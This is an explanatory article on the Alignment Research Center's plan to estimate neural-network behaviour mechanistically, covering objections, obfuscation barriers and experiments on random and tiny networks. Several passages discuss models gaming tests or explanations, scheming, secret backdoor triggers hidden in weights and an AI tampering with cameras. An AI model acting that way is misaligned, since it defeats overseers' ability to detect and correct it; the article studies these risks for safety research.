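In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is the no-coincidence principle, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. When mathematicians and physicists have found a surprising result in a calculation, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of a table, they have in essentially every case eventually found an analysis that agrees with it. Neural networks are the exception so far. For example, nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, how often it solves problems of a certain kind, though that rate is easy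 to measure. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from the earlier cases only in how complex they are.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. The history of mathematics offers some support, since mathematicians could reliably explain by hand the surprising patterns they found by hand. But ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes it can find the explanations too. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

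The full statement of the MSP mainly concerns the first bet. If it is true, good advice exists, but finding that advice could still be computationally infeasible. A variant in which an algorithm builds the advice during training addresses the second bet.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. His estimate is at the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi reported for his former colleagues, although they were judging an earlier version of the plan. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about one-fiftieth, for example from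 20% to 19.6%.

He also thinks that if the plan is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific technical claim. The claim is less specific than it sounds, because the word "mechanistic" is undefined. But ARC says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and a year without progress on them would be hard to dispute.

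### Objections

One commenter on Christiano's post called the plan a bet on P = NP, the idea that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Someone replied, admitting that the plan might well fail, but said this had little to do with P = NP. The MSP avoids the most obvious conflict with P ≠ NP, because an estimator that matches sampling doesn't have to decide whether a logical formula has any solution. If only one assignment in $2^{100}$ satisfies the formula, sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero, and the estimator can too.

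A more serious objection is that alignment may not be a property of a network's calculations. The same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what a person meant, what they had allowed, and what happens afterwards, and none of this is in the weights. An estimator gives a number for a precisely defined question, but somebody still has to choose the question. Winer largely accepts this. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the problem of what to align a model to, and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently. The MSP could succeed completely without solving this problem.

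Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanation. ARC answered that a mechanistic estimate, unlike a test, could also cover situations that developers can't produce, so training could penalise a model that would behave badly in them. This works only if the estimate is accurate even when training has pushed the model to make it look good, a harder case than any ARC has solved.

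Others worry that a short explanation of how an AI performs some task could help people build AIs that perform it more efficiently. Wu and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, since they expect that training on mechanistic estimates could match or improve on the efficiency of current methods. The objection is hard to answer because being more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation would make the method useful for both safety and capabilities.

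One commenter also asked whether the plan would still work for AIs that keep learning after release. The MSP concerns one fixed $\theta$, so somebody would have to keep updating the advice as the weights changed.

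## Limiting the claim to models that training produces

If the MSP is true, every network has advice good enough to match sampling, but developers would still have to find that advice. Cryptography suggests that for some networks they can't find it from the finished weights alone.

### Finished weights that nobody can read

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) scrambles a program so that an observer can't tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, describes it more loosely as producing code that reveals nothing beyond the program's outputs. Cryptographers have proved that no method can achieve this stronger guarantee for every program, but iO's weaker one is still enough to prevent anyone from finding a trigger by inspecting the finished weights.

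Suppose program A outputs 1 on every input. Program B contains a 200-bit string $y$, and outputs 0 only if a function $G$ turns its 100-bit input into $y$. $G$ is a pseudorandom generator, so nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from random strings. What B does depends on how its author chose $y$:

- If $y$ is random, almost certainly no input produces it, because $G$ can reach at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. B then always outputs 1, as A does, and iO makes their scrambled versions indistinguishable.
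- If $y$ is the output of $G$ on a secret input, B outputs 0 on that input. But nobody can tell this $y$ from a random one, so nobody can tell this B from the harmless one.

Therefore, nobody can efficiently tell a scrambled A from a scrambled B with a secret trigger. A neural network can compute either program, so no efficient analysis of finished weights can find every trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved a related result, that a defender can lose even when given the input that activates the trigger.

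A single bad input in $2^{100}$ is also too rare for sampling to find, so this example doesn't threaten the MSP. Scrambled code causes a different problem. Sampling would soon estimate the average output of a scrambled A as 1, but a mechanistic estimator can't extrapolate from the inputs it has run, so it needs advice about how the program works.

Good advice for the scrambled A exists. It could consist of the original program and the random bits used to scramble it, and the estimator could check it by repeating the scrambling. But an efficient way to recover this advice from the finished code would also distinguish A from B, which the argument above rules out. Obfuscation therefore doesn't refute the general MSP, which is only the claim that good advice exists, but it prevents anyone from efficiently finding that advice from the weights alone.

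### Three ways to narrow the class

ARC needs a class of models that excludes those whose advice nobody can find. There are three natural restrictions, and they require very different assumptions.

| The claim covers only models that | It leaves out | It assumes |
|---|---|---|
| some efficient search could find | weights that only an astronomically long search could pick out | a limit on computing power |
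| someone observed throughout training | finished models with no record of their training | access to the whole run |
| have the simple structure gradient descent is said to favour | scrambled models, even if an efficient process could make them | a fact about today's training methods |

Limiting computing power does not remove the barrier by itself, because someone could write a harmful model and obfuscate it well within the limit. Access to the training run helps, because an observer would see the model before it was obfuscated. ARC's proposal combines these two restrictions.

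### An explainer that runs beside training

ARC calls its proposal the "train and explain" version of the MSP. It treats training as an algorithm $T$ that turns a random seed $s$ into the network's parameters, $\theta = T(s)$. The seed contains all the randomness in the run, such as the initial weights and the choice of training examples at each step. An explaining algorithm $E$ takes the same seed and produces the advice, $\pi = E(s)$.

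The Alignment Research Center claims that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and that every training algorithm $T$ has an explainer $E$ with $\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T))$. For a context $c$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $g_s(c)$ be the estimate that $\mathbb{G}_M$ produces from the network $T(s)$ and the advice $E(s)$. Let $\mu_s(c)$ and $v_s(c)$ be the true average and variance of that network's output in that context. For every $\varepsilon$, the estimator must be mechanistic, keep to the same time limit as before, and satisfy

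$$\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\Big[\big(g_s(c) - \mu_s(c)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\big[v_s(c)\big].$$

Because $E$ has the seed, it can follow every step that $T$ takes. If $T$ writes a program and then scrambles it, $E$ can write the original program into the advice. If $T$ returns random weights, $E$ has almost no time to compute anything, but the weights also have no structure to explain.

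The averages now run over seeds as well as contexts, which weakens the guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an average variance of 0.25, the estimator could be completely wrong about every context in one training run out of 40,000 if it was perfect in the rest. Developers who train one model would probably accept those odds, but they would no longer have a guarantee about their particular model.

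The general MSP is the special case in which neither algorithm has a limit on computation. An unlimited $T$ can ignore the seed, examine every possible $\theta$, and return the one for which the estimator does worst even with the best advice. An unlimited $E$ can try every permitted advice string and return the best. If the inequality holds for this pair, it holds for every $\theta$. ARC conjectures more broadly that, for any limit on $T$'s time or memory, some $E$ within the same limit can find adequate advice.

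Like the general MSP, this is only a claim that a suitable $E$ exists for each $T$, so somebody still has to design it. When ARC announced a contest for estimators that work on networks with random weights, where no advice is necessary, it explained that it hopes to start from such estimators and adapt them at each step of training.

Winer says the explainer would add each fact to the advice as the model learned it. The fact might be scientific, such as that a compound cools refrigerators well but destroys ozone, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in a Go position. If a harmful plan relied on a fact that no human knew, the estimate of the probability of catastrophe would still take that fact into account. This is how ARC addresses the imitator of the best-informed people, which defeated its earlier proposals for ELK. Winer accepts that this loosely amounts to training a second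 model that is honest by construction. He expects developers to use the second model to align the ordinary network, which they would then deploy.

### Whether explaining can keep pace with training

The time limit on $E$ is the part of the claim most likely to fail. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument that $E$ might meet it. Suppose an explanation never needs more parameters than the model it explains. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, that many would be enough to explain why it associates "happy" with "smile". If developers found a model by trying every possibility, they could find its explanation the same way in no more time, provided that checking an explanation takes no longer than testing a model. For example, finding a 30-bit model takes at most about a billion attempts, and so does finding a 30-bit explanation.

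A more realistic search improves one model by small random changes. The argument then has to hold at every step, so a small change to the model must never require a larger change to the explanation. ARC thought that if the argument worked for this search, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent too.

But an explanation can be larger than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take about 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds with the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise from random cells, so a search through random cells should find them if it runs for as long as the model's simulation.

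Primality testing is a harder case. A search might find the Fermat test but not the stronger, more complicated Rabin–Miller test. ARC would like to specify the stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and randomising them, using fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself has. Christiano saw no obvious way to do this, though he thought one might exist. He also said that even a short description wouldn't be enough, because one of the two tests might be easier to learn by gradient descent.

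The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has more recently suggested that the advice could be a compressed form of the network, but this idea has the same gap. ARC says it is unclear whether an explainer would have time to find the compressed form while training finds the network. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said ARC was prepared to give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training.

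### Unverified advice and a doubled bill

As in the general MSP, the estimator doesn't have to check the advice. For example, if $T$ tried a million random networks and kept the one with the highest average output, an explainer that followed the run could include this in the advice, even though someone with only the winning network couldn't confirm it.

Accepting such statements is safe here because the guarantee covers $T$, $E$ and the estimator together. If the inequality holds for a particular explainer, its advice is accurate enough on average, so nobody has to verify each string. But the guarantee protects only people who run the explainer themselves. The bank that buys a finished loan classifier would have to trust the company's advice as much as its model, and the company could have written any advice it liked.

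If $E$ takes as long as $T$, the total computation for training doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it small compared with a catastrophe. The formal statement allows a larger tax, because $O(\text{Time}(T))$ permits any constant factor. An explainer that took five times as long as training would satisfy it, but a developer racing against competitors might not be willing to run one.

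### Could gradient descent scramble its own work?

Developers could do without an explainer if ordinary training never produced scrambled structure. Some limits on gradient descent make this plausible. For example, a parity function multiplies together a secret subset of its inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. A learner that has identified 49 of the 50 inputs in the subset still does no better than chance, because the missing input reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent learns through small improvements, so it has no partial progress to build on. Being almost right about a cryptographic function usually doesn't help either.

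Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, made this precise for gradient descent with some noise in its steps. They proved that its error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac{1}{m} + C\Big)^{1/4},$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $m$ the number of examples in each step. $J$ measures how far training would move the network if the labels were random. $C$ is the cross-predictability, which measures how well a typical function in the class predicts another. For products of 50 inputs out of 100, $C$ is about $10^{-29}$. If every step uses all possible data and $J/\sigma$ is 1,000, the error is at least 49.99%, whatever the starting weights.

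When each step uses one example, $m = 1$ and the bound gives no limit. Abbe and Sandon show that the limit does disappear in this case, because training on single examples, known as stochastic gradient descent, can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy and even with some noise. The proof uses a starting network whose weights make the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. An efficient program can build this network without information about the function to be learned.

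The theorem concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that the finished weights would be unreadable. But the network could imitate an algorithm that scrambles its result before storing it. A proof that gradient descent never produces obfuscated models would therefore need an assumption about the starting weights, the noise or the number of examples per step. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training then fails on any function that random networks hardly predict.

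Experiments have not settled the question. Kaneko's language models failed to learn a secret weighted sum from 10,000 examples, which suggests that ordinary training has trouble with at least one cryptographic rule. But a network can be hard to explain without any cryptography. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC offers as difficult tests for anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. Better methods may explain these networks, so their difficulty doesn't show that training hides structure. But it does mean we can't yet expect trained networks to be readable just because gradient descent favours simple models.

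One commenter on Matolcsi's criticism of ARC's plan compared gradient descent to Bayesian model selection, which starts with a prior (an initial probability for each possible set of weights) and updates it on data. The commenter hoped that an explainer that learned in a similar way would accept as a brute fact only what the network itself had learned as one, and would therefore never accept deception without explaining it. Matolcsi replied that even a prior that favours simple models doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. He said the explainer would have to account for the scheming even if this didn't help it explain the model's performance, and he couldn't see what prior would ensure that.

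Christiano is trying to avoid depending on what training favours. He says most other alignment research bets that developers can adjust some detail of training to get a model that behaves well in new situations. He thinks capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, and he wants ARC's methods to work even then. Considering only the models that gradient descent prefers would make the methods depend on training again, and a change in starting weights or training method could invalidate that restriction without anyone noticing.

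### Starting from a model that already exists

Observing the whole run is demanding because developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and uses most of the computation. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. Matolcsi asked what the explainer should explain during pre-training, when the behaviour that developers care about doesn't exist yet. ARC answered at the time that it should explain why the model predicts text well, in enough detail that post-training could easily turn the result into an explanation of, say, why the diamond looks safe. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory, since pre-training gives the model general abilities that post-training can adapt, but he found it daunting.

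Christiano's 2026 plan to build a single explanation of the whole network partly answers this. The explainer records structure as it appears, so it no longer needs a list of behaviours and the questions can come later, but the plan doesn't make the task smaller.

This restriction also doesn't help with Matolcsi's practical worry that a company may say it is only post-training a model from several years earlier. As he understood it, ARC thought this could be fatal to its plans, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. In the formal statement, if $T$ begins with a finished model, that model's weights are part of $T$. A suitable $E$ may still exist, with advice about the old model built into it, but finding that advice means analysing finished weights, which is where the barrier applies. A company that had kept its code, data and random seeds could in principle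 repeat the original run for the explainer, at the full cost of training.

Real data, such as text from the internet, pose a further problem because they are not generated from a seed. Winer allows an estimator to learn about the data from samples, provided that it analyses the model mechanistically. For example, suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, which happens to be 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is about 0.135%. Counting failures among 1,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.12 percentage points. Using the same samples to estimate the average, and then calculating the failure rate from the bell curve, gives a typical error of about 0.014 percentage points.

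That advantage depends on knowing that the data follow a bell curve. A description of real text would have to be a large trained model, which developers would also need to explain. Winer considers it safe to treat the data as a black box because gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way. He makes an exception for poisoned data. The distinction is also less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model's actions determine much of the data it receives.

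Matolcsi raised one more case, in which the AI protecting the diamond hires people or builds another AI to do the work. The explanation "It is competent and wants the diamond to look safe" would fit the footage whether the new AI guarded the vault or tampered with the cameras. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds. He said ARC's agenda "tells you how to align AI systems in the current paradigm" but doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned, and that ARC could only offer AI researchers the same techniques it offers human ones.

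That is narrower than the formal claim, which covers every training algorithm and every architecture. Under the narrower claim, each new method of building AI would need its own explainer. For example, Christiano expects that people who wrote a chess program by hand would also have to write some of its explanation by hand, and he conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

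## Small and random networks as test cases

A claim about every network must hold for the simplest ones too, so ARC looks for failures in classes small enough to study closely. A method that can't match random sampling on these classes is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a simple class may lack whatever makes real models difficult. But with tiny or random networks, researchers can check an estimate by running the network billions of times, and they can sometimes prove how large the error will be.

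### From one neuron to a whole layer

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to get a sum $Z$, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs that follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Then $Z$ also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is

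$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$ and $\phi(t)$ is the curve's height there. Here the average is 0.399. The formula is exact and takes a handful of operations, while random sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to bring its typical error down to 0.001.

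The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves or are independent. Mean propagation still treats every sum as a bell curve and calculates its variance as if the neurons below were independent. Suppose two neurons read the same input $x$, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Their outputs each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If a later neuron subtracts the second output from the first, mean propagation gives the difference a variance of 0.682 and predicts an average output of 0.329. But the difference is $x$, whose variance is 1, so the true average output is 0.399.

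Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together. These two have a covariance of −0.159, which raises the variance of the difference to $0.682 + 2 \times 0.159 = 1$ and corrects the estimate. The method can still give a wrong estimate, for example if the later neuron adds the two outputs and reverses the sign. Its sum is then $-|x|$, which is never positive, so the neuron always outputs 0. Covariance propagation has the right mean (−0.798) and variance (0.363) for this sum, but it estimates an output of 0.026 because it assumes the sum is normally distributed, which gives positive values some probability.

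Correcting this requires information about the shape of the distribution, which cumulants provide. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. In general, cumulants $\kappa$ are the quantities that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \cdots X_k] = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{S \in \pi} \kappa[X_s : s \in S],$$

where the sum covers every way $\pi$ of dividing the $k$ variables into groups. For two variables this reads $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y]$, so $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the covariance. The third-order cumulant of a single variable measures how lopsided it is. For bell curves, every cumulant from the third order up is zero.

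Higher cumulants can also capture dependence among variables that are independent in pairs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let $Z = XY$. Any two of these variables are independent, so their covariance is zero. But any two determine the third, and the joint cumulant $\kappa[X,Y,Z]$ is 1. Cumulant propagation estimates each layer's cumulants, up to some order $K$, from those of the previous layer.

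### Averages of random products

The first problem ARC tackled after adopting the matching sampling principle (MSP) was geometric. Each of $k$ random directions in $n$-dimensional space divides the space into two halves, and the task is to estimate what share of the space lies on the positive side of every direction. In a plane, two directions at right angles leave a quarter of the points, and two directions 60 degrees apart leave a third. The answer therefore depends on the angles between the directions, and $2^{-k}$ is only a first guess. The same calculation gives the probability that a single layer of ReLU neurons outputs all zeros.

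Let $h_t(x)$ be 1 if the point $x$ is on the positive side of direction $t$, and 0 otherwise. The share is the average of the product $h_1(x) \cdots h_k(x)$. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the algorithm builds up this product one factor at a time:

1. Start with the constant 1.
2. Multiply by the next $h_t$, and replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that has the smallest average squared error.
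3. After the last direction, calculate the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The degree $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d$ is at most the number of samples the method must compete with. With $n = 100$ dimensions and 10,000 samples, $d$ is 2. Fitting each polynomial the obvious way would then require multiplying by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, which takes about 100 million operations per direction, compared with about a million for sampling. ARC avoided this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when their inputs follow a bell curve.

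The method extends to other averages of products in which each factor comes from one random object. The share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula is one example, with a factor for each clause. Another is the permanent of a grid of random +1s and −1s. To calculate a permanent, pair every row with a different column, multiply the entries at those positions, and add up the results over all possible pairings. For a grid with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ the permanent is $ad + bc$. It equals the average of

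$$x_1x_2\,(ax_1 + bx_2)(cx_1 + dx_2)$$

when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, so it too is the average of a product with one factor for each row.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls these methods relatively general and competitive with sampling. The guarantee holds on average over random instances, and the estimator needs no advice because the instances have no planned structure. Even small departures from randomness make the problem harder. ARC believed it had a solution for directions drawn from some lopsided distributions, but it had none for arbitrary ones or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

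### Wide random networks

The most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Wu and colleagues consider MLPs with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and each input coordinate from a standard normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over random inputs. Estimating the average over all such networks would be trivial, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the answer is zero.

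With $K = 2$, the algorithm is a version of covariance propagation. It starts from the inputs, whose means are 0 and whose covariances are all 0. At each layer it does the following:

1. It passes the means and covariances through the weights, which is exact.
2. It treats each neuron's sum as a bell curve and calculates the mean and variance of the neuron's output from formulas like the one above.
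3. It multiplies the covariance of each pair by the probabilities that the two neurons are active.

The third step is a shortcut that relies on the network being wide. In a random network of width $n$, two different neurons have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 for 256 neurons. If both have variance 1 and are active half the time, the shortcut gives a covariance of 0.0156, while the true value is 0.0159. In the earlier example, where the correlation was −1, it would have given −0.25 instead of −0.159.

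A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 however wide the network is, so the algorithm calculates variances separately and exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one for odd $K$, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

Tracking higher cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation. This table shows how the squared error and the computation change with the width $n$ for a fixed number of layers. The compact version stores the highest cumulants in a factorised form that gives the same answer.

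| Highest order $K$ | Squared error | Computation | Compact version | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $n^2$ | same | $n^3$ |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $n^3$ | same | $n^4$ |
| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | $n^5$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^6$ |

Covariance propagation takes about as much compute as $n$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor, and is roughly as accurate as sampling with $n^2$ runs. The proven advantage is smaller because the theorems have to cover every error target. For an error slightly below $1/n^2$, the algorithm has to move up to $K = 3$ and use the full compute for that level. Sampling would take about $n^4$ operations to reach that target, the same as the basic algorithm but $n$ times as many as the compact one. Wu and colleagues therefore prove that the basic version matches sampling, and that the compact version beats it by a factor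 of $n$ once the target is about $1/n^2$ or smaller.

The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, width that grows without limit, and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They bound the average error over random networks, so the error on a particular network could exceed the bound. Wu and colleagues believe the polynomial restriction can be removed with more work.

### How it compares with sampling in practice

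Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They got the true averages by running each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) inputs, and they measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications.

At a width of 256, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the sample points more evenly than random sampling does, gained only a factor of 1 to 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

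The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. With $K = 3$, going from 8 layers to 32 would multiply the squared error by 64, while the accuracy of sampling doesn't depend on depth. Narrow networks are also difficult, and tracking more cumulants can make the estimates for them worse.

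The algorithms' advantage over sampling was smaller in running time than in FLOPs, because unoptimised code for a small share of the operations took most of the time. They were still faster than sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. The FLOP counts also leave out redundant work that a better implementation would avoid.

For GELU and tanh, the algorithm calculates some one-dimensional averages by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points. Wu and colleagues concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic, and the informal definition of "mechanistic" makes this hard to settle.

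### Rare events and training without samples

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. On networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, they gave the $K = 3$ algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs can't reliably detect a probability much below 1 in 5,695, and for rarer events it does worse than always guessing zero.

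The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, around 2 in a million. It beat every alternative down to about 2 in 100 million. The second-best method measured the mean, variance and skew of the last sums by sampling, then extrapolated to the tail, so part of the algorithm's lead comes from calculating the skew more accurately than sampling can. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. A catastrophe with probability $10^{-18}$, like the one in ARC's example with three conditions, would therefore be far too unlikely for these methods to estimate, even in a network with no learned structure.

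Gradient descent can also train a network by reducing the estimated error instead of a measured one. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. Ordinary training on random inputs did slightly better for the same number of FLOPs. One possible reason is that the small network's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. Another is that sampling errors differ at each step and tend to cancel out, while the errors of a deterministic estimate can push the weights in the same direction every time.

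### A contest for better estimators

ARC is confident that better algorithms exist for random networks. In May 2026 it opened a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, to find them. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. The organisers compare the estimates with averages from about a billion runs.

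Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. ARC wants to learn how far language models can advance its research on problems with a clear score. Phase 1 made the networks four times as deep as in the warm-up (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), and Phase 2 made them wider and shallower (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

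| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Layers ÷ width | FLOPs allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

Each round's budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network. Based on the conjectured error, Phase 1 should be the worst round for cumulant propagation and Phase 2 the best.

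The entries fit that pattern so far. In the warm-up, the leading programs appear to have been variants of ARC's compact $K = 3$ algorithm, combined with trained networks that took its estimates as input. In Phase 1, one entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, argued for improving the sampling instead. The method uses each random input together with its negative, so the average input is exactly zero. It then adjusts the inputs so that their covariances are also exactly right. This adjustment roughly halved the squared error, from $8.81 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4.18 \times 10^{-6}$, with almost no extra computation.

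A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), adds 75% of an estimate from a form of covariance propagation to 25% of an estimate from sampling of this kind. It reported an improvement of 24.85% over its baseline on 100 public networks. Simple arithmetic accounts for a gain of this size. If the two errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times as large, these are the best weights, and the squared error of the mixture is

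$$0.75^2 \times 1 + 0.25^2 \times 3 = 0.75$$

times that of covariance propagation alone.

These write-ups may not represent the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. Prizes for the best score give entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and the organisers will decide the prizes using networks nobody has seen.

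ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The mixed entry doesn't refute this, since someone may still find a purely mechanistic method that beats it. But it does show that sampling can improve a program's score, even on networks whose proportions favour ARC's method.

### Training only the last layer

The contest networks have no learned structure for advice to describe. The Alignment Research Center first seriously tried to handle learned structure in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained by gradient descent.

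Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work once the second layer is trained. It can drop the higher cumulants of a random network because they are small, but training can choose second-layer weights that make them large. For example, the second layer might pick out a combination like $Z = XY$, where the covariances are zero and everything of interest is in the third-order cumulant.

ARC's alternative starts by approximating the network's output, before the final activation function, with a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients serve as the advice. They determine all the cumulants of that output, though each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of coefficients. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the method must compete with, the advice can hold all the coefficients needed. ARC believes an explainer could learn them alongside gradient descent,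 as the "train and explain" version of the MSP requires.

The remaining problem is adding up the infinite sums quickly enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is far larger than the input. For layers that are merely large, ARC had made substantial partial progress by late 2025, mainly by looking for groups of terms too small to matter. Even a complete solution would cover only one trained layer, and ARC thought the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

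### Tiny networks trained on simple tasks

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, is a collection of small, trained networks. The networks in the family that ARC has studied longest are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, the right answer is the third position.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. A state $h$, with one value for each neuron, carries information forward:

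$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big).$$

After the last number, a third set of weights turns the state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network in the family reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has two neurons and 10 parameters, and ARC found a perfect set of weights by hand. With those weights, the state after the first number is $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$, and after the second it is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

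The trained network follows nearly the same plan with less exact weights, and errs in about one case in 13,000. ARC explained this figure without running the network on examples. The ReLU network is piecewise linear, with six regions. In four of them, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network in effect compares the two numbers, but with coefficients that differ by about 1 part in 2,048. It therefore errs only in a thin wedge where the numbers are almost equal, which covers about 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048 \approx 13{,}000$ cases.

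ARC judges such an explanation in two ways. The MSP compares it with sampling, and this estimate does much better, since sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Surprise accounting sets a standard for full understanding by requiring that the explanation contain no more surprise than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. Checking the signs and sizes of weights took 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions took 4, and finding two near-matches to within 1 part in 2,048 took 11 bits each. ARC considers the total of about 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation done in training.

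Checking every region becomes impossible as sequences get longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The next network ARC studied has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to avoid repeating checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure than in the first case.

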